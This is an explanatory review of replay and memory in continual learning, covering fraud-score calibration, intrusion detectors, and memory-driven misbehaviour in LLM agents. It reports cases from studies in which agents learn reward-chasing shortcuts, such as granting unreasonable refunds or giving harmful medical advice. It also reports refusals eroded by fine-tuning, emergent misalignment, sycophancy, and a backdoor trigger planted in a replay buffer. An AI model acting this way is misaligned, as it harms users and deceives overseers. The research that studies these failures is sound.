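Studies of people suggest that replay serves more than one purpose. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* used brain scans to find that replay during rest correlated with later changes in people's choices. It also links replay to surprise, but notes that a surprising event need not change any later decision. In *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that before a choice, people replayed possible future paths more strongly when planning was more beneficial. After feedback, people were more likely to replay paths they had visited less often in the recent past. Wimmer and colleagues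 interpret this as a way of preserving memories, which makes it closer to historical replay than to recent replay.

Based on these findings, engineers could test systems that rank events by whether replaying them would change a decision, or that deliberately revisit what they haven't seen lately. The ranking would be difficult in a neural network that learns in small steps, because one update rarely changes a decision. Almost every event would have a gain near zero, even if a hundred similar updates together would change the decision.

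Operators also can't learn from biology how much to oversample alarming events. An animal that flees from a harmless noise loses a little time, while one that ignores a predator may die, so evolution could favour exaggerated estimates of danger. A payments company, however, needs to know how likely fraud is. Even if brains replayed threats far more often than they occurred, the company would still have to test whether doing the same improved its model.

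### From sleep to forgetting curves

*Can sleep protect memories from catastrophic forgetting?* reports that early remedies for catastrophic forgetting, such as making a network's internal representations overlap less, helped only in specific cases. In 2022, Tadros and colleagues added a phase modelled on sleep, in which they fed the network noise instead of training examples and adjusted its connections with local rules, which depend only on the activity of the units at each end. This recovered old tasks that the network would otherwise have lost. Google's 2026 sleep framework imitates sleep much more loosely, since it trains the model on examples that the model generates.

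Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FOREVER*, borrow from research on human forgetting. The Ebbinghaus forgetting curve describes how people lose new memories quickly at first and then more slowly, which is why spaced-repetition schedules put reviews close together early on and further apart later. Earlier replay methods had counted the intervals in training steps. But a step with a high learning rate changes a model much more than one with a low rate, so FOREVER measures time by how far the weights have moved:

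1. After each training step t, the program calculates the size of the change in the weights, Δ(t) = ‖Θ(t) − Θ(t−1)‖. It counts only the LoRA weights.
2. It adds these changes up from the start of the current task. The total is the model's elapsed time.
3. The total over the first 24 steps defines one "day" for that task.
4. Training replays stored examples from earlier tasks when the total reaches 1, 2, 4, 7, 15 and 30 such days.
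5. During replay, the program also penalises the weights for moving away from Θ*, their values at the end of the previous task. The replay loss is the loss on the old examples plus β · ‖Θ − Θ*‖².

The size of β depends on how fast the model is changing. If r is the recent average update divided by the average over the first 24 steps, then

β = 0.001 × clip(1 + γ(r − 1), 0.5, 3),

where γ sets the sensitivity and "clip" keeps the multiplier between 0.5 and 3. With γ = 1, β doubles when recent updates are twice as large as the early ones. "Replay strength" here means how strongly training holds the weights near their old values, and has nothing to do with how often it draws each example.

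Suppose the first 24 steps move the weights a total distance of 12, and that distance counts as one day. Day 7 then comes at a distance of 84. Training reaches it at step 144 if later steps average 0.6, or at step 204 if they average 0.4. A schedule that counted 24 steps as a day would always replay at step 168.

Feng and colleagues tested FOREVER on three benchmarks, which were a series of five text-classification tasks, a longer series of 15 tasks, and SuperNI, a series of 15 text-generation tasks. They used 1,000 training examples for each task and stored 20 of these (2%). The table gives the average score across all tasks at the end of training for the small model Qwen3-0.6B. The last column gives the average change in score on earlier tasks since the model finished learning them, averaged here over the three benchmarks.

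| Method | Five tasks | 15 tasks | SuperNI | Change on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further training without replay | 47.2 | 36.0 | 8.2 | −19.2 |
| Replay at fixed intervals | 65.1 | 64.5 | 34.7 | −11.5 |
| VBM | 71.5 | 68.1 | 41.3 | −5.0 |
| FOREVER | 72.9 | 69.4 | 42.1 | −4.2 |
| Training on all tasks together | 77.4 | 77.8 | 48.2 | – |

In Feng and colleagues' results, FOREVER had an average score of 61.5, which is 1.2 points above the best rival, VBM, another method inspired by the forgetting curve. They stress the larger gain over SSR, which scored 58.7 and which they call the strongest replay-based rival. FOREVER also beat VBM on SuperNI with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, by 50.6 to 49.0.

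Much of the benefit comes from widening the intervals. In a test on one ordering of the SuperNI tasks, with the same amount of replay each time, evenly spaced replay scored 40.9 and FOREVER's schedule scored 42.5. Simply doubling the interval (1, 2, 4, 8, 16) scored 42.3, with slightly less forgetting. Reversing the schedule, so that replay came late, lowered the score to 37.2. These results are good evidence for frequent early replay, but they give little reason to prefer intervals taken from human memory.

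The case for measuring time by weight changes is weaker. Counting steps instead of weight changes lowered the score from 42.5 to 41.3. Yet under the weight-based measure, day 7 fell between about steps 140 and 180 across the tasks, not far from step 168, where it falls with fixed 24-step days. The published results don't explain why such small timing differences would matter so much. Feng and colleagues also acknowledge that weight changes are only an indirect sign of forgetting. A large change might leave old skills intact, and a small one might damage them.

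FOREVER would need changes before an operator could use it on live traffic. Like SuRe, it relies on known task boundaries, both to reset its clock and to save Θ*. Its replay protects older tasks but doesn't amplify last week's incidents. If the 20 stored examples are a random sample, an event that occurred once among a task's 1,000 examples has a 2% chance of being stored.

### Agents that copy their own past

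When an agent that stores episodes receives a new request, its context includes the most similar past requests and what it did for each one. As the store changes, the agent may answer the same request differently, even if its weights are fixed. To test for behaviour drift, an operator therefore has to keep old copies of both the store and the weights.

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) describes agent drift as a progressive decline in agents' behaviour over long use, and projects that it could cut task success from 87.3% to 50.6%. These figures come entirely from simulated workflows, so they depend on Rath's assumptions about how agents decline and are less informative than experiments with working agents.

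Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents that used GPT-4o-mini in most experiments. One writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks in network traffic. Each began with 100 or 180 stored examples, then worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks. The researchers compared four rules for adding completed tasks to the store. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

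| What the store adds | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every completed task | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Tasks an LLM judges successful | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Tasks that match the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to "experience-following", the tendency of an agent's output to resemble a retrieved output more closely when the new request is more like the retrieved one. A stored mistake therefore leads to similar mistakes, which the agent then stores too. To check this, they gave the driving agent the same retrieved examples but replaced its own past outputs with the correct ones. Performance improved immediately, and under the two looser rules the gap between the corrected and uncorrected versions kept widening as the agent completed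 more tasks.

Most operators can't use the best rule in the table, because it relies on correct answers that a deployed agent doesn't have. Xiong and colleagues use it as a stand-in for careful human review. The LLM judge is more realistic, but with it the driving agent did worse than with its original examples.

They also tried deleting records that the agent had retrieved several times with bad results on average. When they judged results against the correct answers, deletion raised accuracy on network attacks from 63.3% to 67.7% and on hospital records from 38.9% to 42.7%. When they used the LLM judge instead, accuracy on network attacks fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, presumably because its judgments led the system to delete useful records.

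Deleting records that the agent seldom retrieved shrank the stores by roughly 60% to 85% and changed performance by less than two points. But this rule would be risky for rare events. If a type of fraud appears once a year, the agent will not retrieve its record in the meantime, and the rule will delete the only relevant example before the fraud returns, with little effect on average accuracy.

### One rewarded refund

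Stored episodes can also make an agent less safe, even when they come from ordinary programming work. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B complete software tasks for three rounds and summarise the strategies it had used. They then put those summaries in its context and asked it to write malicious code. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% without the summaries to 54.4% with them, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

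In another experiment, a customer-service agent handled 100 simulated interactions, and the researchers tested it with ten requests after every ten interactions. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, when safety collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, according to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. Shao and colleagues conclude that this led it to associate refunds with good ratings.

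Here, a rare event gained influence without any replay or weight update. One episode in about 60 was enough, because retrieval can return the same episode whenever a similar request arrives. The evidence is limited, since each measurement used only ten requests and the researchers inferred the cause from the logs. They could have tested it directly by deleting that episode and repeating the run.

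A larger test used 40 histories that the researchers wrote by hand for sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each history, a shortcut had earned good feedback but would now harm the user or the business. In one medical case, an agent told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leading models at the time, took the harmful shortcut in more than 60% of cases, and no model did so without the stored history. Because the researchers designed the histories to encourage the shortcut, the test shows that the failure is possible but not how often it would happen in ordinary use.

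Telling agents to treat memories as references and decide for themselves reduced harmful choices in these cases from 71.8% to 51.4% on average. The coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

### Removing a bad episode

An operator can delete a bad episode from a store in seconds, and the agent will never retrieve it again. But the agent may already have acted on it and stored the results as new episodes. If the service agent gave 20 more refunds after the rewarded one, the store also holds those 20 examples of the same mistake.

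Many agents turn their episodes into general rules, which then guide later episodes. Deleting a wrong rule leaves the episodes it influenced, and the agent can derive the same rule from them again. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this error reproduction. They found an association between earlier and later flawed rules, as this would predict, but that doesn't prove the earlier rules caused the later ones.

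Their solution is to store episodes but not rules. For each task, the agent retrieves a few episodes and either uses them directly or writes temporary guidance from them, which the system then discards. The researchers compared this with saving the guidance for later, on household tasks in a text-based world (ALFWorld) and on simulated online shopping (WebShop). The figures are success rates on new tasks.

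| Model and test | Guidance discarded | Guidance saved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Discarding the guidance can leave errors behind, because the episodes it shaped remain in the store. For their analysis, Wang and colleagues attach to each episode a list of the saved rules the agent had in its context during that episode. An operator could use these lists to find every episode that a bad rule might have affected. But the lists show only that the agent saw the rule, so deleting every episode whose list includes it would also remove sound ones.

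A bad episode changes many weights slightly, so there is no separate record to delete, and every later update starts from the changed values. The operator can go back to a checkpoint saved before the episode and repeat the later training without it, provided the later data still exists. The operator also has to delete the episode from the replay buffer, or the model will train on it again. If the updates went into a LoRA adapter, discarding the adapter restores the original model but also loses everything else learned through the adapter.

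Further training may repair only part of the damage. Shao and colleagues studied a model that trained on coding problems it had set itself. Its safety declined gradually over 200 steps, whereas the service agent's collapsed suddenly. Extra safety training raised one such model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its starting level. This is a single result from a light intervention, and longer training might have done better.

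Episodes are easy to delete from a store, which is a reason to put new ones there first and train on them later, much as complementary learning systems theory describes. A delay of a few weeks would give the payments company time to discover that a customer's fraud report was false before the report affected the weights. The delay would also make the training data more off-policy and, if the fraud was real, postpone a useful update to the weights.

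## What over-replayed incidents do to alarm rates and risk scores

If one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, a model that never raises an alarm is right 99.99% of the time. Drummond and Holte argue in *Severe Class Imbalance* that a classifier must clearly beat such a trivial rule to be useful. Standard training can still produce the trivial rule. Elkan (2001) notes in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that when all classes but one are rare, C4.5, a decision-tree learning program, often prunes its tree to a single node that gives every case the common label. Neural networks have a related problem, since at this base rate 99.7% of random batches of 32 payments contain no fraud.

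A missed incident can also do far more harm than a false alarm. Elkan gives the following gains and losses for a bank deciding on a card payment of x dollars.

| Decision | Payment is fraudulent | Payment is legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | +$20 | −$20 |
| Approve | −x | +0.02x |

Refusing a fraudulent payment counts as a gain because it may prevent further fraud, while refusing a legitimate one counts as a loss because it annoys a customer. If a $1,000 payment has a probability p of being fraudulent, refusing it is worth 40p − 20 dollars on average and approving it is worth 20 − 1,020p dollars. The bank should therefore refuse whenever p is above 3.8%, even though most payments it refuses near that level will be legitimate.

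Replaying frauds more often helps with both problems, but it also changes what the model's risk scores mean.

### How replay inflates a risk score

The change is easiest to see in odds, p/(1 − p), which compare the chance that a payment is fraudulent with the chance that it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the odds for a payment with features x are

odds(fraud | x) = odds(fraud overall) × P(x | fraud) / P(x | ordinary).

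If training draws each fraud k times as often as it occurs, relative to ordinary payments, the first factor grows k times. The second stays the same, because neither frauds nor ordinary payments look any different. A model that fits the new training mix perfectly will therefore give a payment with true risk p a score of

s = kp / (kp + 1 − p).

A payment with a 5% risk has odds of 1 to 19. With k = 10, the odds become 10 to 19, and the score is 10/29, or about 34%.

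Discarding ordinary payments distorts the scores in the same way as replaying frauds. Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi, in *When is Undersampling Effective in Unbalanced Classification Tasks?* (2015), derive the formula for undersampling, which keeps every fraud but only a fraction β of the ordinary payments. Their formula matches the one above with k = 1/β, so keeping one ordinary payment in ten distorts the scores as much as replaying every fraud ten times.

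| True risk | Score with k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 50.3% | 90.1% |
| 5% | 34.5% | 84.0% | 97.9% |
| 20% | 71.4% | 96.2% | 99.6% |

The last column matches the payments company's update cycle, in which the filter and the sampling rule together multiplied the odds of fraud by 900. An ordinary-looking payment still gets a fairly low score, but one with a true fraud risk of 1% gets a score of about 90%.

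### More alarms at the same threshold

Suppose the company's million weekly payments fall into four groups, and it raises an alarm when a score exceeds 50%.

| Group | Payments | True risk | Frauds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 80% | 40 |
| B | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| C | 400 | 5% | 20 |
| D | 999,450 | 0.002% | 20 |

A model with accurate scores flags only group A, which catches 40 frauds and raises 10 false alarms. With k = 10, group B's score rises to 71%, so the model flags that group too and catches 60 frauds in total, with 90 false alarms. With k = 100, it also flags group C and catches 80 frauds, with 470 false alarms.

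The first step adds four false alarms for each extra fraud caught, which the company may think worthwhile, and the second adds 19. The company could have had exactly the same alarms from the accurate model by lowering its threshold, first to 10% and then to 2%. Replay with a constant k therefore has no advantage here, unless the extra training also helps the model distinguish the groups.

Inflated scores do more harm when other calculations use them. Accurate scores add up to an estimate of the number of fraud cases that week, which is 100 in this example. With k = 10, the scores add up to about 458.

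They also lead to bad decisions when the operator has already chosen its threshold to reflect costs, because the cost of missed incidents is then counted twice, once in the threshold and once in the replay rate. Approving a $1,000 payment with a 1% risk of fraud earns Elkan's bank $9.80 on average, while refusing it loses $19.60. With k = 10, the payment scores 9.2%, above the 3.8% threshold, so the bank refuses it and ends up $29.40 worse off on average.

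Elkan proves that an operator can change the training mix instead of setting a cost-based threshold. For $1,000 payments, replaying frauds 25.5 times makes a 50% threshold equivalent to one of 3.8%. For $100 payments, the right threshold is 15.5%, which takes a replay rate of about 5.5, so no single rate suits both. An accurate probability can be used for payments of any size. Elkan recommends training on the data as given and applying the costs afterwards, partly because rebalancing had little effect on the Bayesian classifiers and decision trees of the time. A neural network that has too few incidents to learn from may still need the extra replay, in which case the operator can correct the scores afterwards.

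### Dividing the odds by k

The correction reverses the distortion:

p = s / (s + k(1 − s)).

With k = 10, a score of 10/29 corrects to 5%. Elkan gives the correction for any change in base rate, which an operator can also use to update scores when fraud becomes more common. If the base rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000 and the frauds otherwise look the same, every payment's odds of being fraud double.

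*Calibrating Probability with Undersampling for Unbalanced Classification* (Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and colleagues, 2015) studies the correction on several real datasets. The bias from undersampling left the ranking of cases unchanged, so an operator that investigates the 1,000 highest scores each week can ignore a constant k. However, the bias significantly affected calibration (how well scores match actual frequencies) and the accuracy of the final decisions. The paper also shows how to adjust the threshold to compensate.

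With limited data, resampling can change the ranking too, because the model has to estimate different quantities from a different number of examples. Undersampling spreads low risks further apart, which makes them easier to put in order, but it leaves the model less data and so makes its estimates noisier. *When is Undersampling Effective in Unbalanced Classification Tasks?* finds that undersampling helps to rank two similar cases with risk near p when

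β / (p + β(1 − p))² > √(v_s / v),

where v_s and v are the variances of the model's estimates with and without undersampling. With β = 0.1, the left side is 4.8 at a risk of 5% and drops below 1 for risks above 24%. In a simulated task with 5% positive cases, the condition held for 89% of test cases after full balancing, and among these the rank correlation between estimated and true risk rose from 0.30 to 0.75. With 25% positive cases, it held for 66% and the correlation rose from 0.59 to 0.79. Among the others it slipped from 0.90 to 0.87. Replay discards no ordinary cases, so it avoids that loss of data, although repeating an incident adds no new information about what other incidents look like.

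### When the correction gives the wrong answer

Dividing the odds by k assumes that the model has fitted its training mix correctly. Suppose a network has trained only briefly on the replayed frauds, and its score for a payment with a 5% risk has risen to 15%, short of the 34% it would reach with full training. Dividing the odds by 10 then gives 1.7% instead of 5%. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford, 2024) notes more generally that the formula does not account for the model's own errors.

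The alternative is to fit a second, small model that converts scores into probabilities, using data with the natural share of incidents. Platt's scaling, a popular method, fits a logistic regression to the scores. Phelps and colleagues prove that its usual form can't properly correct even a model that has fitted the undersampled data perfectly. The true correction shifts the log-odds by a constant, log β, but under Platt's scaling the corrected log-odds rise in a straight line with the raw score. The method works for models whose scores err in one particular S-shaped way. For other cases, Phelps and colleagues recommend fitting a flexible curve to the log-odds of the scores, which performed well across their simulations and a forestry dataset. This takes a lot of data when incidents are rare, and a full week of the payments company's traffic would supply only 100 frauds.

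A single k also fails when training draws some frauds more often than others. Elkan's proof holds only if the mix of cases within each class stays the same. If the company replays last week's gift-card frauds 30 times and older kinds of fraud once, gift-card payments need a much larger correction than other payments.

Prioritised replay breaks the same assumption, because an event's error depends on both its features and its label. Consider payments with true risk p that the model scores at s. Each fraud among them has an error of 1 − s and each ordinary payment an error of s. If priorities are the errors raised to the power α, as in the rule of Schaul and colleagues, and there are no importance weights, the pushes on the score balance when

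p(1 − s)^(1 + α) = (1 − p)s^(1 + α).

The score's odds are then the true odds raised to the power 1/(1 + α). The table shows the results for α = 0.6, assuming up-to-date priorities and a model flexible enough to fit each level of risk separately.

| True risk | Score | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.32% | 32 |
| 1% | 5.4% | 5.6 |
| 5% | 13.7% | 3.0 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 79.8% | 0.44 |

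Low risks look too high and high risks look too low. No single value of k can correct this, but in this idealised case raising the odds to the power 1.6 would.

*Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias* (Zadrozny, 2004) describes the information needed to correct for biased selection. Established methods can correct for selection that depends only on the label. When selection depends on features and label together, the operator can't recover the true relationship between them from the selected records without data on whatever controlled the selection. The operator has this information for the replay step, because it set the sampling probabilities. It can therefore apply the full importance weight to each draw during training, instead of applying a single correction factor at the end. It usually knows much less about how records reached the buffer, especially if an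 earlier model's alarms determined which payments were checked.

### Frauds that nobody has reported yet

Delayed labels have the opposite effect and make scores too low. Suppose victims have reported only 40% of last month's frauds when training begins, and the company treats every unreported payment as ordinary. Among payments with a true fraud risk of 5%, only 2% are labeled as fraud. Replay with k = 10 raises the model's score for these payments to 17%, still above the true risk. Dividing the odds by 10 corrects for replay but lowers the score to 2%, which is the chance that a payment is fraudulent and has already been reported.

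Replaying recent events makes the problem worse because the newest records have the least complete labels. Prioritised replay worsens it further because it favours wrongly labelled examples. For instance, if the model correctly scores an unreported fraud at 90% but the record is still labelled legitimate, training lowers that score each time the record is replayed.

The company could wait until most fraud reports arrive before storing any payments, or it could add confirmed frauds immediately and hold back only the payments that seem ordinary. Adding frauds early would speed up learning but raise the share of fraud in the buffer, and k would have to account for that increase. The early frauds would also be the kinds that victims notice quickly, so the model would still learn late about frauds that take months to discover.

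In *Continual Anomaly Detection*, a survey that has not been peer-reviewed, Faber, Kanan and colleagues (2026) list delayed and partial labels among the field's basic difficulties. They argue that researchers should test how human feedback helps under realistic delays and labelling budgets.

### Faults learned as normal

Many detectors of equipment faults and network attacks learn only what normal data looks like and raise an alarm when new data departs from it. One example is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. After training on normal readings, it reconstructs them well but makes larger errors on unfamiliar ones. The size of the error is the anomaly score.

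For these detectors, replaying incidents too often can stop the alarms. Suppose a pump monitor flags any vibration pattern to which it assigns a probability below 0.1%. A worn bearing produces a strange pattern in one of every 5,000 readings, and nobody notices, so the system stores those readings as normal. Under uniform replay, the monitor learns a probability of 0.02% for the pattern and still flags it. If training draws the strange readings ten times as often, that probability rises to about 0.2% and the alarms stop. Prioritised replay could easily cause this, because it draws high-error readings more often and unfamiliar readings have large errors. Once the monitor stops flagging the pattern, the system stores later examples as normal too.

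Storing only the readings that raise no alarm would exclude many faults, but it would also prevent the detector from learning legitimate changes. On computer networks, new devices, protocols and software updates change what normal traffic looks like. A detector that never trained on the changed traffic would keep flagging it.

In their survey, Faber and colleagues describe contaminated "normal" logs and anomalies in replay buffers as practical problems, and cite earlier work that uses expert feedback to keep anomalies out of the buffer. They also warn that drifting thresholds and training on its own mistakes can degrade a detector long before the headline figures show it. They don't measure how large these effects are, but they call for stress tests that deliberately add anomalies to the training data to show how much contamination a given replay rule can tolerate.

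### What intrusion-detection studies measured

In *Augmented Memory Replay-based Continual Learning Approaches for Network Intrusion Detection* (2023), Amalapuram, Channappayya and Tamma trained detectors on several datasets to separate attacks from benign traffic. In one of them, CICIDS-2018, the most common attack type has 2.1 million more examples than the rarest. They divided the data into a series of tasks, each containing both benign traffic and attacks, and used a buffer of 13,333 events for the larger datasets.

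Their replay rule, ECBRS, extends the class-balanced storage of Chrysakis and Moens. The original rule uses the buffer's contents to determine which classes are common, but several attack types can hold equal numbers of slots even if one is far more common in the stream. ECBRS also counts how many events of each class have arrived in total. To make room for a rare attack, it overwrites an event from the class with the highest total. Once that class is down to a minimum number of slots, ECBRS overwrites events from the class with the next-highest total.

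The researchers also tested maximally interfered retrieval (MIR), which replays the stored examples whose loss would rise most after the next update. The table gives ROC-AUC averaged over five runs. ROC-AUC is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen benign event, so 0.5 is no better than chance. AnoShift covers about ten years of traffic.

| Method | CICIDS-2018 | AnoShift |
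|---|---|---|
| MIR with random storage | 0.500 | 0.620 |
| Original class-balanced rule | 0.998 | 0.941 |
| ECBRS | 0.998 | 0.948 |
| MIR with ECBRS storage | 0.992 | 0.934 |

Choosing examples by their loss was useless on CICIDS-2018 until the storage rule accounted for class. Even then, it did slightly worse on these two datasets than ECBRS alone. These results strongly support balanced storage as a way to learn to recognise attacks. But ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores, and multiplying every event's odds by 10 or 900 leaves that order unchanged. A detector with a ROC-AUC of 0.998 could still raise far too many alarms at a fixed threshold, and the study doesn't report false-alarm rates, which would show whether this happened.

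In *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026) split the CICIDS2017 dataset into four stages that introduce new attacks. Earlier evaluations had usually included benign traffic in only one early stage, although a working detector processes it every day, so they added a second test in which benign traffic returns at every stage. Their method uses a class-balanced buffer and includes benign examples in every replay update.

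It reached 99.94% accuracy in the usual test and 99.89% in the new one. Ordinary further training without replay scored 0.52%, and iCaRL, an older method that also stores examples, scored 87.7%. The 0.52% score is probably what happens when the latest training data consists entirely of incidents, since a model recently trained only on attacks isn't penalized for labelling everything an attack. Ariffin and colleagues found that even a little benign traffic at each stage reduced forgetting.

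High accuracy on this dataset doesn't guarantee a tolerable number of alarms elsewhere. On a stream with one attack per 10,000 events, a detector with 99.89% accuracy would make about 1,100 mistakes per million events, compared with 100 for a detector that never raised an alarm.

Ariffin and colleagues also corrupted the buffer on purpose. When they flipped the labels of stored examples, accuracy fell from 99.95% to 0.53%, which any operator would notice. In a subtler attack, they planted examples with a particular pattern in the timing of network packets, so that the detector would misclassify any traffic with that pattern. The detector misclassified 95% to 100% of such traffic, while overall accuracy stayed above 97%.

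## How a few unusual examples can change a language model's general behaviour

An LLM uses the same weights to write code, give medical advice and refuse harmful requests, so training it on one of these tasks can change how it does the others. In a fraud detector, which does only one task, replaying incidents too often distorts only one kind of output.

For a small training step, a simple formula approximates this side effect. The gradient of an example's loss gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and ordinary training moves the weights the opposite way. If training takes a step of size η on example i, the loss on another example j changes by about

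−η · ‖gᵢ‖ · ‖gⱼ‖ · cos φ,

where gᵢ and gⱼ are the two gradients, ‖g‖ is a gradient's length and φ is the angle between them. If the gradients point the same way, training on the first example also improves the model's answer to the second. At right angles there is almost no effect, and if they point in opposite directions, the second answer gets worse. Two examples can be related in this way without sharing a subject. For instance, training on one-word answers might make wordy openings less likely, including the polite sentence that begins a refusal.

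### Harmless examples that weaken refusals

The formula suggests that examples with large gradients, which change the weights most, have the largest side effects. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, using Dolly, a collection of 15,000 harmless instructions and answers. They chose three sets of 3,000 examples: those with the largest gradients, those with gradients closest to the median, and a random sample. They then fine-tuned (further trained) two finished chat models on each set and sent each resulting model 520 harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of replies that a safety classifier judged unsafe.

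| Fine-tuning data | Qwen-2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Moderate gradients | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random selection | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| High gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

Training on the high-gradient set made Qwen almost nine times as likely to comply with a harmful request, even though none of the training examples asked for anything dangerous. It also moved both models' outputs closer to those of their pretrained versions, which had not yet been taught to refuse. Bach and colleagues think that safety training makes a small change on top of a huge amount of pretraining, and that high-gradient examples partly reverse that change. They looked for signs of this reversal in the direction of the gradients and found modest correlations in the final layers, but they call this result preliminary.

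Their remedy is a filter that works on each batch during training:

1. Calculate the loss on every example, and drop those more than one standard deviation from the mean. This leaves about 68% of the batch.
2. Calculate the gradient length of each remaining example.
3. Train on those closest to the median length, up to 20% of the original batch. With a batch of 32, that is six examples.

The researchers then fine-tuned models on four datasets in turn, covering general instructions, mathematics, medicine and reading comprehension. Averaged over the checkpoints, the filter cut the rate of unsafe replies from 36.7% to 10.2% for Qwen-2.5-7B, from 44.2% to 18.3% for LLaMA and from 16.6% to 6.0% for a smaller Qwen model. Random sampling gave 31.1%, 31.9% and 11.8% respectively, so training on less data explains only part of the improvement. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients was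 even safer, but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points. The filter makes training take about 50% longer.

Limiting the length of the gradients, which is more common and takes less computation, only reduced Qwen's rate to 31.2%. This shortens each step, but the model still trains on the same examples, so the direction of the gradients must matter as well as their size.

These results are indirect evidence about models that learn from deployment, because the data came from a fixed collection and the high-gradient examples weren't incidents. Most had an unusual format. Answers in the high-gradient examples averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for the moderate group, and many were classifications or short factual answers where the model would normally have written more. The short answers may explain some of the large gradients, because an average over a dozen tokens varies more than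 one over 50.

The filter could let through a harmful reply in the model's own fluent style, because its gradient could be small, and remove a terse correction from a user. It also conflicts with prioritised replay. The high-gradient examples had an average loss of 5.23, compared with 2.33 for those with moderate gradients, and SuRe, which stores the most surprising text, ranks sequences by this kind of loss. Its buffer might therefore collect the kind of example that did the most damage here, although neither study tested this.

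### Bad advice in one field, harmful answers in others

A model can generalise more widely from the content of its training examples than from their format. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with code that contained a security hole. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. This effect, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour in general, is called emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, report that the rate of harmful answers was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected afterwards for interesting behaviour, but 6% on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance.

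Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment in other fields in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each question they generated a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned when trained on any of the sets of wrong answers, but not when trained on the correct ones. A model trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and an operator's reviewers are also more likely to miss them.

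Reinforcement learning also made a reasoning model, o3-mini, broadly misaligned when an automatic grader rewarded wrong answers. The same could therefore happen when a deployed model is trained on rewards such as thumbs-up ratings, which probably contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy. The results were milder with more realistic data. Models that learned to cheat on real coding problems became more deceptive but not broadly misaligned. Training on text written by people caused broad misalignment only in models that were already slightly misaligned or had become slightly incoherent.

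Other models vary greatly in how they respond to such training. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, were significantly more misaligned than their secure-code copies in both training runs. Reckless medical advice, however, affected all 12. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

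Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and sycophancy. For each behaviour they calculated

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before),

so a rise from 20% to 60% gives 0.5. The average ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Fine-tuning on good answers to the same prompts left the average near zero, so the bad answers were responsible. However, Ministral also lost 6.7 points of ability, which may have inflated its score, and the method of fine-tuning may have had little effect on Qwen3.8 because of its unusual architecture.

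Domingues and colleagues found no clear link between model size and susceptibility, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found a strong one. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Domingues and colleagues tested models only up to 70 billion parameters and so couldn't have detected a threshold at 200 billion. They also trained each model only once on each dataset, and Schreiber and Goldstein's results show that a second run can give a different result.

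### Why the behaviour spreads

Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to characters that the model learned from its pretraining text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret, and looked for features that became more active after training on wrong answers. The most influential feature, which they named the "toxic persona", responds to speech by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned versions suppressed such answers.

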